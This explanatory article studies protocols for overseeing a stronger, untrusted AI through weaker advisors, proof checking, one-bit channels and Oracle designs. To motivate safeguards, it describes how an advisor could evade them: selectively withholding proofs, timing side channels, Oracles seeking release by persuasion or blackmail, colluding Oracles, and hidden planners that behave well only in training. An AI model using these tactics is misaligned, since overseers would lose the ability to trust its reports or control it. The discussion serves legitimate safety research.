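# Interaction protocols for overseeing a stronger AI with weaker advisors, and the limits of formal verification

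## The problem of taking advice from a system smarter than its user

An interaction protocol is a fixed set of rules for dealing with an AI system that is more capable than its user and that the user has no good reason to trust. The rules specify what the user may ask, what the system may answer, how the user checks the answers, and when the user acts on them. AI safety researchers study such protocols because a powerful system may be worth consulting long before anyone can confirm what goals it has. Some hope to use AI systems of intermediate ability to help design the protocol for a stronger system and to prove that the protocol is safe.

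### An employer who cannot judge the work

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), illustrates the difficulty in Arbital's *Adversarial collaboration* with a story about an employer who hires much cleverer staff. If their job is to arrange the components on a chip, this causes no trouble. The employer measures each layout and pays for the best one, so what the staff privately want makes no difference.

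Then the employer asks the staff to design an AI that will be smarter than any of them and will act on its own in the world. The employer can build and test whatever the staff propose, but no amount of testing can distinguish a loyal machine from one that secretly serves the staff. The disloyal machine would pass too, because the staff earn their reward when it looks loyal while the employer watches.

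The employer could instead read the proposals and reward only those that are understandable and clearly good. The staff would then focus on making their proposals convincing, and Christiano warns that most compelling ideas may not be good ones. Scrutinizing proposals strictly enough that only sound ideas could pass might work, but it could easily take more effort than coming up with the ideas.

The employer in this story stands for the principal, the weaker party, whose goals count and who decides whether to use the advice. The principal can be a person or an AI that people already trust. The staff stand for the advisor, an AI that may be more capable than the principal. The advisor may share the principal's goals or have different ones. The principal cannot tell which, so a protocol has to work in either case.

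### Answers that are easy to check, and answers that are not

Chip layouts and AI designs differ in how hard they are to check. Factoring is a clear example of a problem whose answer is easier to check than to find. Finding the two primes that multiply to 8,051 by hand takes a lot of trial and error, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. As the numbers grow, the search becomes far harder, while the multiplication stays quick. *Verification in ML* (Kolli and Anand, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, presents this as an exchange in which a party with unlimited computing power finds the factors and sends them to a party with modest computing power, which multiplies them to check.

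That exchange is a small interaction protocol. The principal sends a number, the advisor may reply only with two numbers, a computer multiplies them, and the principal uses the answer only if the product matches the number sent. A treacherous advisor could refuse to help, but it could not get the principal to accept wrong factors.

Formal proofs can also be hard to find but quick to check, on a much larger scale. Mathematicians had looked for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, since 1859. The proof that Levent Alpöge released in November 2026 had 17 million lines of code. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one independently written program checked and accepted the full exported proof in under 28 minutes.

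Nothing comparable exists for a business plan or a public policy. Suppose an advisor recommends that a company move into a new market. The quality of that advice depends on how customers and competitors react over several years, which no short calculation can settle. By the time the results are in, the company has spent the money, and even a good result may have been luck. Many plans will also look about equally promising to the principal, so an advisor with its own aims can recommend the one that suits it. One partial remedy on Christiano's list is to ask for "self-verifying" proposals, which are demonstrably bad if they are bad at all. This makes some questions checkable, but not most of them.

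### Checking a claim by asking questions

Until the 1980s a proof was a written list of formulas that followed from axioms by fixed rules. *Interactive Proofs and Zero Knowledge* (Kalai, 2025) describes how Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff changed this. In their interactive proofs, a powerful prover makes a claim, and a weak verifier checks it by exchanging messages with the prover. The verifier may make random choices that the prover cannot see.

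Lecture slides from the Technical University of Munich illustrate the idea with a pair of socks. The verifier is blind and holds one sock in each hand. The prover claims that one sock is red and the other yellow, and says which is which. The prover then turns away, and the verifier tosses a coin and swaps the socks only if it lands tails. The prover turns back and has to say which hand holds the red sock.

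A truthful prover gets this right every time. If the socks are identical, the prover can only guess, and is right half the time. A cheating prover therefore survives two rounds with probability 1/4, ten with probability 1/1,024, and twenty with probability of about one in a million. After twenty correct answers, the verifier has strong grounds for believing that the socks differ, even though it still cannot see the difference.

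Two properties make this a proof. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim. Soundness means that no cheating prover can convince the verifier of a false claim, except with small probability. Kalai's formal definition asks for surprisingly little:

- if the claim is true, the verifier accepts an honest prover with probability at least 2/3;
- if the claim is false, the verifier accepts with probability at most 1/3, whatever the prover does and however much computing power it has.

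The two fractions are arbitrary, because the verifier can repeat the exchange many times and go with the majority, which pushes both kinds of error towards zero. The sock example does better than the definition requires, because the honest prover always succeeds and a cheating prover's chance of success falls to 1/2^k after k rounds. A rejection is less informative than an acceptance. Kolli and Anand point out that a verifier who rejects has merely not been convinced, and the claim may still be true.

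The guarantee holds "whatever the prover does", which makes it attractive to anyone with a smarter advisor. The verifier does not have to outthink the prover, because cleverness does not help in guessing a fair coin toss. Kalai explains that the tosses must be secret, because otherwise a prover could work out the whole conversation beforehand and hand it over as a written proof, and interaction would add no power. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that, with secret randomness, interactive proofs exist for every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it takes exponentially long. All of these problems have an exact mathematical statement, so the method still cannot check the business plan.

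### What a proof assistant checks

The socks can also mislead a careful verifier. Suppose that both are red and one has a faint stain. The prover can follow the stained sock through every swap and pass all twenty rounds, although the claim about the colours is false. The game establishes only that the prover can tell the socks apart. A formal proof also establishes an exact statement, called its specification, and even a flawless proof is little use if the specification is wrong.

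Or suppose that the socks are identical but the prover can hear them rustle when the verifier swaps them. The coin flip is no longer secret, so a cheating prover passes the test again. The rustle is a side channel, which is a way for information or influence to pass that the formal model does not represent. An AI advisor allowed to answer only yes or no could still send information through the time it takes to reply.

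Both problems carry over to proof assistants such as Lean, the best known, which check every step of a formal proof. Subramanian's (2026) notes on a lecture by Cameron Freer, *Lean*, describe its design as a small trusted checker paired with untrusted search. A person, a program or a language model may produce the proof by any means, and the kernel, a core of roughly 8,000 lines, then accepts or rejects it. The method works for software as well as for theorems. Engineers at Amazon Web Services used it to model Cedar, their system for deciding who may access what, and found four bugs that testing had missed. The idea of an untrusted AI proving a protocol safe is therefore plausible at first sight, because the principal would not need to trust the AI or even follow the argument.

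But the kernel only checks a proof against the stated theorem. It can't check whether that theorem is what the author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. However, Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement as written compiles but is false.

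This slip is harmless, since nobody can prove a false statement. It is worse when the formal statement is weaker than the intended one, because it can have a valid proof and readers can easily miss the error. Xena reports that of 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, around 38 came with code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the code had passed Lean could have wrongly concluded that the main theorem had been verified. For another recent result, the classification of finite simple groups, the statement alone requires about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have checked a crucial part of them.

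Certifying the Riemann proof took more than running Lean's kernel. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts had already vetted the formal statement, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Lean has had a bug that let its kernel accept false proofs, so volunteers also ran several checkers written in different programming languages. They ran these checkers on an inert export of the proof, which malicious code in the original files could not affect. This last precaution guards against a side channel rather than a mathematical error, and an adversary able to write 17 million lines would have had plenty of room to use one.

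### Setting one advisor against another

Long before proofs on this scale were practical, researchers proposed making a powerful AI safer by only letting it answer questions. This limits what the system can do directly, but someone still has to judge its answers, which is the same problem the employer faces.

Christiano's suggestion in *Adversarial collaboration* is to hire a second team. Team A proposes an idea and earns its reward if the employer likes it. Team B earns its reward by persuading the employer that the idea is bad. Ideally team B is the more capable of the two and can eavesdrop on team A's thinking, which would make deliberate deception very hard. The details take some care:

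- Team B might go easy on a proposal that it privately favours, so both teams must care about winning much more than about what the employer ends up doing.
- Team B might also try threats or emotional appeals, or insist that the flaw is real but too subtle to explain. The employer can call such cases a tie, drop the idea and pay team B nothing.
- After a rejection the employer should hire a fresh team A, so that nobody gains from having a first plan shot down.

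The Arbital essay does not present any of this as a complete solution. The approach has a fairly clear weakness, in that it depends on the employer being easier to persuade of a real flaw than of an invented one.

In *Advisor games*, Christiano tried to turn the idea into a precise test. A friendly advisor and an adversarial advisor each propose a decision, such as a diagnosis for a patient, and a human judge questions both without knowing which is which. The friendly advisor tries to help the judge do well at the task, and the adversarial one tries to make the judge do badly. A solution is an algorithm for the friendly advisor and a protocol for the judge, and it succeeds if the judge gets good results whatever the adversary does. By this standard, an image-recognition system is understandable if it can convince a blind person that its output is correct.

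Christiano then found a way to win the game that defeats its purpose. The friendly advisor runs some algorithm that works. If the two advisors disagree about the output, the judge asks about the halfway point of the computation to find which half contains the disagreement, then repeats the process on that half. About thirty questions narrow a dispute over a billion steps to a single step, which the judge can check by hand. A cryptographic record of the intermediate results stops either advisor from altering them. The judge now knows for certain who ran the algorithm faithfully, but has learned nothing about whether the algorithm gives good diagnoses. The judge has to trust the algorithm instead of the advisor, and the game was meant to make that trust unnecessary. As with the stained sock, a sound procedure has answered a question close to the one that mattered, but not the same. Christiano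 lists several patches, such as keeping the judge ignorant of how the friendly advisor works, and finds none of them very satisfactory.

The hiring story offers two other approaches. One is to work only with staff who are no smarter than the job requires, which keeps the capability gap, the difference in ability between the overseer and the system overseen, as small as possible. The other is to ask smart staff how to get reliable work out of smart staff. Adversarially Robust Augmentation and Distillation (ARAD), which Cole Wyeth and Abram Demski proposed in 2025, combines both approaches in a chain of increasingly capable advisors.

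Whether any such scheme can work depends on the answers to three questions. Can weaker AIs design a protocol for dealing with a stronger one and prove that the protocol is safe? What limits does the protocol need on the questions asked, the answers given and the capability gap? If the proof is correct, what could the stronger AI still do that the proof does not cover?

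## A chain of advisors, each slightly stronger than the last

Wyeth and Demski began by observing that someone can study decision theory, make better decisions as a result, and still want the same things as before. Most people also expect to choose better when they have longer to think, and don't worry that the extra time will make them work against their own goals. Wyeth argues that understanding how an agent can become smarter without changing its values would be significant progress on alignment.

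A human brain can only improve so far, so at some point most of the thinking has to move to a computer. ARAD therefore combines augmentation, which makes the principal smarter by adding an advisor, with distillation, which copies the result into software.

### One round of the scheme

The first principal is a person whose values the people running the scheme endorse. Wyeth would run it with many such people in parallel, so that no single person ends up with all the power. They would need to be careful and disciplined as well as clever, and he describes the ideal candidates as "brilliant warrior monks".

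Developers then build an advisor slightly smarter than that person. This is hard to arrange because language models are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. An early advisor might be another person with access to a language model. Making an advisor much too smart is more dangerous than making it not smart enough, so developers have to test its abilities rigorously. Wyeth now doubts that anyone can reliably limit what a language model can compute.

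The principal and the advisor communicate only through the protocol, and software may enforce parts of it. The goal is a mathematical guarantee that the advice the principal chooses to use does no harm in expectation, that is, on average over the possible outcomes, though a single piece of advice could still turn out badly.

Nobody has designed such a protocol yet, and Wyeth says that most of the mathematics remains to be done. His intuition is that he could take advice from someone as smart as himself who was sealed in a box and thinking one and a half times as fast. He would be free to ignore anything he couldn't check, and with enough care he could avoid being seriously misled. For a real protocol, he suggests starting with much stricter limits, under which isolated advisors receive only theorems and return only automatically checked proofs.

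Developers train the advisor to produce advice that the principal can use, so a proof that the protocol forbids the principal to read would earn nothing, however good it was. The main threat here is withholding, where an advisor deliberately fails at selected proofs to steer the principal. Wyeth points out that withholding during training would lower the advisor's score, and he expects ordinary machine learning practice to deal with most of the problem. This seems optimistic, because an advisor could avoid the penalty by trying its hardest in training and withholding only once people rely on it.

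The last step is to train a successor to act as the principal and her advisor did together. Suppose the principal is an engineer who has to secure a data centre. She asks for proofs of forty statements about its software, receives thirty, and keeps the ten unproven components offline. Developers record many decisions like this and train the successor on them. If the training works, the successor has the engineer's values and is more capable than she is. It becomes the principal in the next round, and developers build it a new advisor slightly smarter than it is.

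A simpler plan would be to copy a good researcher and run the copy at ten times human speed. Wyeth would find this very promising if the copy stayed faithful over long periods. But rival models could probably run just as fast and be smarter too, so he wants to add ability before making the copy. Another option is to skip the copying and have the human principal and the first advisor decide together when to consult a second advisor. Those three would then decide when to consult a third, and so on. Wyeth expects this version to need more resources and perhaps to stop scaling at some point.

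### What a weaker advisor can contribute

The chain is only useful if the advisor at one level helps the principal deal with the advisor at the next. Wyeth and Demski explain why it doesn't help to have the weaker advisor prove that some type of advice from the stronger one is safe to take. A proof checker accepts a valid proof from anyone, so the stronger advisor could supply the same proof with its advice, and the principal wouldn't need the weaker advisor.

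The weaker advisor must therefore contribute something other than a complete proof. Their answer is that a principal can safely do things with a slightly smarter advisor that would be reckless with a much smarter one, and that some of these things make the next advisor safer to consult. They give five examples, from the least ambitious to the most:

1. The principal practises using a formal proof machine.
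2. The advisor searches for security flaws in the software that will run the next protocol. It might also prove that a faster proof checker is as secure as the one the principal already trusts.
3. The advisor proposes a protocol, within set constraints, and proves it safe.
4. The advisor supplies heuristic arguments, which fall short of proof but may be strong enough to justify trusting a protocol that nobody can formally verify.
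5. The advisor teaches the principal to reason better, which helps with many problems, including the design of the next protocol.

These are hopes rather than results. The post's worked examples are small gambles with a single advisor, and Wyeth and Demski acknowledge that the examples don't show how one advisor could prepare the way for another.

The first two uses are the best justified. It makes sense for the principal to build skill by practicing with a weaker advisor before meeting one that could exploit a beginner's mistakes. A security flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out, so the principal can benefit from a report of one without trusting the advisor much. The stronger advisor could find the same flaw, but by then the principal would already be talking to it through the flawed software. A report of no flaws is much less useful, because the weaker advisor may have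 noticed one and kept quiet.

The other three uses depend more on the advisor's weakness. A computer can check the proof in the third use, but not the reasons for choosing that protocol over others with valid proofs. A very capable designer could choose one with a side channel, perhaps in collusion with an advisor further up the chain, and Wyeth and Demski would not let a superintelligence do this job. Heuristic arguments and lessons in rationality can't be checked mechanically, so they are safe only if the advisor isn't clever enough to mislead the principal. Unfortunately, the uses that would most extend what the principal can do are also the first to fail if the advisor is smarter than intended.

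### Amplification and the cost of going slowly

ARAD resembles Christiano's older scheme, iterated amplification, in which a person splits a hard question into parts, gives the parts to many copies of an AI assistant, and combines their answers. Developers then train a new assistant to do alone what the whole group did, and repeat the process with copies of the new assistant.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, asked Wyeth whether the difference between amplification and ARAD is where the added ability comes from. In amplification, it comes from copies working together, which can solve problems that none could solve alone. ARAD instead relies on a general training method that could produce an AI of almost any strength, which developers deliberately run only a little further each time. Wyeth agreed, and added that training the advisor through its interaction with the principal also matters.

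Amplification and ARAD can therefore fail in different ways. Amplification starts from an assistant that people already trust, but a large group of its copies may not stay trustworthy after being repeatedly compressed and copied again. Wyeth considers amplification "highly unstable". In ARAD, a smarter mind is available, so the principal doesn't have to split problems into parts that a weaker mind can handle. But nobody trusts the smarter mind, so safety depends on the protocol.

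Byrnes also thought that ARAD would have a high alignment tax, which is whatever a developer gives up in money, time or ability for the sake of safety. A developer following ARAD has a method for building superintelligence directly but has to keep stopping short, while a less careful competitor need not stop. Wyeth accepted that the tax would be "pretty high" but did not think it was the proposal's weak point. He compared it favourably with trying to beat deep learning using a home-made design.

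In a later post, *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Wyeth (2025) drops the advisors and proposes copying a person by imitation, then giving the copy more computing power. He considers this a better plan than ARAD, but he is less relaxed than before about how much more computing power a careful developer would need than a reckless one. He guesses that the gap is more than a constant factor, because human brains are inefficient and not built for rapid self-improvement. If the careful developer always needed ten times as much computing power, enough money could make up the difference. If the factor keeps growing, the careful developer falls further behind however much they spend. Wyeth proposes pausing the more dangerous kinds of AI research, or working out how a copy can improve itself safely, which he expects to be very hard.

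### Whether imitation can copy a person who learns

Developers train an imitation learner to predict what a person would do in a given situation, then let it act on its predictions. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) gives a standard objection that there is no reason to expect such a model to become more capable than the people it imitates. The answer in ARAD is that the successor imitates the principal and advisor together, and the pair is already more capable than the principal alone.

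Byrnes had a different objection. He doubted that imitation can capture how a person spends months working through a confusing subject and becomes an expert, though he accepted that it can capture what they know and how they behave today. He argued that developers would therefore take a "giant and unrecoverable step backwards in capabilities" the first time they replaced the human principal with a copy.

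Wyeth agreed that imitation is not yet faithful enough for his plan, but he argued that this matters less than it seems, because the AI systems he fears are those that cope well with situations unlike their training. The danger is much smaller if nobody can build such systems, and if somebody can, he saw no reason for imitation learning to lag far behind.

Byrnes replied that other methods could succeed where imitation fails. If no human had ever played Go, there would be no games to imitate, yet AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself, could still become superhuman. Wyeth responded that humans learn, so a good enough imitation of a human should also learn.

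Byrnes proposed a test to pin down the disagreement. Researchers would stop AlphaZero's chess training when it reached grandmaster level, a rating of about 2,500. They would show an ordinary neural network the whole history of AlphaZero's improvement up to that point, then freeze the network and have it continue the trend. Byrnes was sure that the network couldn't reach 3,500, a rating far beyond any human's, though AlphaZero itself would with more practice. Wyeth at first also called the claim that it could "certainly false", but later explained that he had been thinking of present systems. He expected a future imitation learner to reach 3,500 if it had the same chess simulator and could play about as many games as AlphaZero.

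Byrnes's next objection looks like the most serious one for the proposal. Developers could restore the lost ability by adding another system that keeps updating the copy as it works. But the result would no longer be a pure imitation, and the case for ARAD's safety rests partly on imitation being safe. His example was a Pac-Man player that learns from people who are all kind to the ghosts. If developers then let it keep training to maximise its score, it will soon stop being kind.

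Wyeth answered that the copy would train only to imitate, with no second objective. It would use better algorithms that stay faithful for longer and learn new things the way the human would have. He conceded that continual learning methods may not work for pure imitation, or that AI systems may start improving themselves before faithful imitation is possible.

Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, develops the objection by distinguishing two learning processes that are easily confused. The first trains the imitator and ends when developers freeze its weights, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned. The second is the learning the imitator is supposed to copy, in which a brain or a program changes its own weights over millions of steps. The frozen network has to reproduce all of those changes without changing its own weights. Byrnes grants that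 an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do this, because it could consider every possible program, including the one that describes the learner. A real network can only represent what its fixed structure allows. It may be able to imitate a person as they are today, or as they would be after a month of studying category theory, but it can't imitate the learning that happens during that month.

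Readers challenged this in several ways. One objection was that a language model can write notes to itself, so its reasoning isn't limited to a single pass through the network. Byrnes replied with another thought experiment, in which developers remove all trace of linear algebra from a model's training data and then give it the textbooks to read. Every sentence would rely on ideas the model had never learned, and so would its own notes. He predicted that it would get nowhere, though nobody has run the experiment. Another reader argued that the real limit is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and that a network with a large memory, updated at every step, might do better. Byrnes accepted this in principle but not in practice.

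Some researchers have trained networks on recordings of another program learning a task, and have reported that the networks learned how to learn. Byrnes thinks the networks only learned the task. He suggests testing this by ending the recordings well before the program stops improving, then seeing whether the network goes on to beat everything it saw. He knows of no experiment in which a network has done this.

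The success of current AI systems doesn't settle the question either, because they are not pure imitators. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that today's leading language models are first trained to predict text and then trained to earn rewards through reinforcement learning.

Several people expect continual learning to improve soon. According to *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026), most of the field treats it as managing a model's context, the text the model can see while it works. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that better use of notes and memory will make this approach quite useful over 2026 and 2027, while *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that methods that change the weights may also be closer than people assume. Neither advance would necessarily help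 ARAD. Byrnes doesn't think notes can replace changes to the weights, and if those changes serve some goal other than imitation, his Pac-Man example applies. Wyeth needs a method that keeps learning with imitation as its only objective. Such a method may be possible, but nobody has demonstrated one.

### Whether the copies would be safe

The copy must be safe as well as capable, and for this Wyeth and Demski rely on Cohen and Hutter's *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025). Cohen and Hutter's main argument is that an AI that gained total control over humanity and then accepted human extinction would be a terrible imitation of a human. No human has ever gained such control, and very few would accept extinction if they did. Training pushes an imitator to become indistinguishable from a human, so anyone who predicts disaster has to explain, step by step, how the training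 goes so wrong.

Cohen and Hutter examine six such explanations and reject them all. Most involve a component inside the imitator that takes over for its own purposes. In one version, a component must decide what to compute in order to predict a person well. It could do this better with more computers, so it tries to seize them. Cohen and Hutter reply that the component's actions have never had a visible effect outside the computation. The simplest view it can take of its actions is that they affect only the computation, so it has no reason to look for a side channel into the world.

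Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, worried that a model imitating human decisions would have to reconstruct the planning behind them and might end up with a planner of its own. Cohen and Hutter address a version of this worry in which the model learns "achieve this goal as well as possible" because it is a simpler rule than "achieve it as a human would". They argue that the simpler rule doesn't fit the data, because humans are often lazy or mistaken, and even their most thorough work looks nothing like taking over the world to make sure of success.

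In another scenario, a hidden planner imitates well during training only so that it can act freely afterwards. Cohen and Hutter observe that such a planner's only task during training is to approve the output of whatever part of the network does the imitating, which takes no intelligence. Further training should therefore replace the planner with something simpler. They admit that this argument is not conclusive, and that it depends on details of network design that nobody can know in advance.

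The appeal to history is weaker than it seems because no human has ever had the power to take over the world at will, so there is no record of what people would do with it. It is weaker still for ARAD. The first copy imitates a human with an advisor, but by the fifth round the copy imitates a pair far more capable than any human, and human history is little evidence of how such a pair would behave. The argument then shows at most that the copy is about as safe as the pair it imitates, and the pair is safe only if the protocol worked in every earlier round.

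Formal results are scarce. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) claims the first formal results for an imitation learner that cannot reset its environment, including limits on its errors after a finite time. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen and colleagues, 2025) is more pessimistic about combining imitation with other training. A common safeguard is to penalise a reward-seeking system for straying from what an imitator of a trusted person would do. According to a summary of the paper, this fails because the imitator is unsure what the person would do in unfamiliar situations, so it gives some probability to actions the person would never take, and the reward-seeking system can exploit those actions. This supports Byrnes's point that imitation doesn't stay safe once developers add another objective. The suggested remedy is an imitator that asks for help when it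 is uncertain.

Wyeth himself now suspects that imitation with very large neural networks is unsafe by default. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* discusses Eliezer Yudkowsky's comparison of an imitator to an alien actress, who has to be smarter than a person to predict exactly what that person will do. Training an imitator could therefore produce a mind more capable than the one it copies. Wyeth accepts this argument but thinks the problem can be solved. He would make prediction easier by giving the imitator recordings of the person's brain activity, then supply older and older recordings as training continues. He would also start from an untrained network, so that a failed copy is unlikely to begin much smarter than the human.

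In the original proposal, Wyeth put the chance of catastrophic failure at around 25%, even if everyone does everything right. The principal might lose its mind because the copy was unfaithful, it spent too long isolated in a simulation, or it read the wrong piece of advice. He thought this would quite likely happen near human level, where people might still recover from it. The 25% figure is a guess rather than a calculation, but keeping the total risk even that low leaves little room for error. If the risk were spread evenly over ten rounds, each round could have no more than about a 3% chance of failing.

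## Limiting what the stronger AI can say, and acting on its silence

Wyeth and Demski's protocol starts from a channel so narrow that an untrusted advisor can only help or stay silent.

### One bit per request

The principal writes a mathematical statement, and the advisor submits a proof or a disproof. Software checks the submission, reports the result and deletes the file, so the principal never reads anything the advisor wrote. If the Riemann proof had come through this channel, people would have learned that the hypothesis is true without seeing any of the 17 million lines.

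A true statement has no valid disproof, so the advisor can't choose the verdict, only whether to deliver it. That choice conveys at most one bit. Over k requests there are at most 2^k possible records of answers and silences, so the advisor can pass the principal at most k bits. This still holds if the principal chooses each request after seeing the previous result, because each result at most doubles the number of possible records. The bound doesn't cover side channels such as timing.

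Such a channel can still be useful. For example, to find the factors of 8,051, the principal can ask the advisor to prove or disprove that the smaller prime factor is greater than 45, then narrow the range and ask again. Seven requests are enough to find the smaller factor, 83, and the advisor cannot lie in any of its answers.

The bound limits how many outcomes the advisor can choose between, but not how much harm it can do. One bit is enough to cause harm if the principal has promised to start a reactor as soon as a proof passes. But when there are few requests, she can check in advance that every possible record would be acceptable to her. Ten requests allow 1,024 records, but forty allow about a trillion, so she would need a general argument to cover them all.

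One reader of the proposal objected with a story in which humanity can send messages to a hostile, expanding alien civilisation and has to bring it down before it destroys us. The aliens' mathematics is about as good as ours is today, and humanity's in the story is a thousand years ahead of that. We have a copy of their internet and know them well, but they ignore every message that isn't a valid mathematical proof. The story doesn't say what we should send, but one candidate is a proof that some fast method breaks the codes protecting their banks. Any proof checker would accept it, and it would do enormous damage.

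Another participant replied that the humans in the story choose which proofs to send. In the one-bit channel, however, the receiver chooses the statement and nobody reads the proof, so the sender has far fewer bits to work with. The objector agreed that this makes a huge difference, but doubted that a society unwilling to pause AI development would accept such a tight restriction.

Wyeth also wants to go beyond formal proofs eventually. He treats the strict channel as an anchor and would loosen it only with theoretical justification, perhaps by letting the advisor choose which of several results to prove. Each such freedom would make the story more realistic, because an advisor that picks one theorem from a list of a thousand can send about ten bits through that choice.

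### Asking about the world

Most questions people would like to ask a superhuman AI are not mathematical statements. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, looked for safe ways to ask a dangerous system about the world. They define an Oracle as an AI that can only answer questions. They assume that the Oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one of its possible answers would eventually get it released, whether through persuasion, blackmail or some subtler effect on the world. An Oracle that valued release above everything else would give that answer.

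Their counterfactual Oracle answers as if nobody will ever read what it writes. Suppose its operators want to know a company's share price in three months. The Oracle produces a number. Usually the operators switch it off with a reward of zero, and only then read the number. Occasionally, at random, they never see the number at all. An automatic system waits three months, compares the number with the real price, and rewards the Oracle for accuracy. The reward is

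R = I × S(F, o)

where o is the Oracle's answer and F is the true value. I is 1 if nobody reads the answer and 0 otherwise. S is a score such as −(F − o)², which is highest on average when o is the expected value of F. Manipulating readers earns the Oracle nothing, because it gets a reward only when there are no readers.

This design does not limit the length of an answer, but it severely restricts which questions the operators can ask. An automatic system must be able to score the answer, and somebody has to find out the truth even when nobody has seen the prediction. To ask whether a medical treatment will work, the operators must be willing to test it in the cases where they never learn what the Oracle predicted. They also cannot ask a second Oracle when they do not see the first answer, because the first Oracle might have foreseen this and predicted a world in which people act on the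 second Oracle's answer.

The answers also describe what would happen if nobody heard them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the public saw a prediction, the company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60% of the predicted figure. For example, a company that would otherwise have made 6 made 7.8 if the public saw a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero when nobody saw its predictions, but not when the public saw them.

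An Oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions would have predicted 10.5 for the same company, because publishing that prediction makes it come true. The profit would be 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5, or 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5. This Oracle would be deciding the company's profit as much as forecasting it. The counterfactual design removes the incentive to do so, but its predictions are wrong about the actual world, where users read them.

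Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth Oracle can only give answers from a fixed list. The operators leave out any answer they think could lead to the Oracle's release, and in the extreme case the list is just yes and no. People read every answer, so this Oracle can help with questions that no machine could score. To decide which research project to fund, for example, a funder could back the Oracle's choice and another chosen at random. The funder would then reward the Oracle based on how much better its choice turned out, even if the comparison is a matter of judgement.

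A short list can't express much. It also works poorly for questions where the answer affects the outcome, because naming a share that will rise may make people buy it. Combining answers is risky too. Suppose the operators trust any message of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which needs 10 bits. They might ask one Oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. Unless they can check and reward the first half before asking for the second, the two Oracles could collude on a 10-bit message that is dangerous even though each half is harmless.

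The counterfactual design depends heavily on the Oracle caring only about its reward. An advisor with a private goal that outlasts its own shutdown could still write a manipulative answer in case somebody reads it. Since the principal in ARAD doesn't know what her advisor wants, the design would require her to make a strong assumption. Restricting the advisor to a short list of answers gives some protection whatever it wants, but it can still pick a false one. The proof channel has neither problem, but it handles only mathematics.

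### What silence can hide

In the proof channel, a proof that passes verification means the same thing whoever supplied it. Silence is harder to interpret. The statement may be impossible to settle from the axioms, it may be too hard for this advisor, or the advisor may be withholding a proof.

The engineer in the data centre asked for forty proofs, received thirty, and left the ten components without proofs offline. If her advisor could have proved all forty statements, it had about 848 million ways to choose which ten to withhold. It might have withheld the proof for the intrusion alarm, which would leave the building easier to break into than before she asked, even though every proof she received was valid.

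A stronger AI's silence may not be deliberate. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's researchers asked its model Claude Mythos Preview to improve the known attacks on AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. At first the model wouldn't engage with the problem, on the grounds that there was nothing easy to find. After a researcher sent a few messages urging it to look for new ideas, it took only days to find a way to speed up the best attack on a weakened version of AES by a factor of 200 to 800. The model had apparently given up too early, but anyone who took its first answer as evidence that no better attack existed would have been wrong.

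### Six dollars or a gamble

Wyeth and Demski use a small game to show how a principal can act on incomplete answers. She can take 6 dollars or gamble. If she gambles, the game draws one of ten numbers with equal probability, and she wins 10 dollars if that number passes a hidden test and nothing otherwise.

The test uses a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. For example, multiplying two primes is easier than recovering them from their product. Each of the ten numbers is an output of the function, and it passes if the third digit of the original input is 1. If the digits are binary, each number has an even chance of passing. On her own, the principal values the gamble at 0.5 × 10 = 5 dollars, so she takes the 6 dollars instead.

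Now a more capable advisor reveals the inputs behind seven of the numbers. She runs each input through the function to check that it gives the right number, and all seven pass. Even if the other three fail, she has a 70% chance of winning 10 dollars, which is worth 7 dollars on average, so she should gamble whatever the advisor's motives.

If the advisor reveals only five passes, the gamble is guaranteed to be worth only 5 dollars, so the principal should take the 6 dollars. The principal should not give the other five numbers even odds, which would raise the gamble's value to 7.5 dollars, because an advisor that can reverse the function may have seen that all five fail and said nothing.

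A principal who ignores this danger might assume that each unrevealed number has an even chance of passing. She will then gamble after seeing just three passes, because 3 + 7 × 0.5 = 6.5. A hostile advisor can exploit this by revealing exactly three passes whenever three, four or five of the ten numbers pass, and staying silent otherwise. This costs her about a dollar a game on average, compared with always taking the 6 dollars. If she counts only the passes she has confirmed, she never averages less than 6 dollars, and with an honest advisor that can reverse all ten numbers she averages about 6.24.

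Her caution is wasteful when the advisor is silent only because it can't do any better. In Wyeth and Demski's other example, the first five numbers come from a function that is moderately hard to reverse, and the last five come from one that is far too hard for the advisor. The advisor shows that the first five pass. It knows no more than the principal about the rest, so it can't have kept quiet because they fail. She can treat them as coin tosses:

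0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 10 = 7.5

This time five confirmed passes are enough, and she should gamble.

The argument works only if the advisor did not supply the numbers itself, because anyone can choose an input, run the function forwards and know the answer without reversing anything. The third digit must also be hard to work out separately, since a function can be very hard to reverse in full and still reveal one digit of its input.

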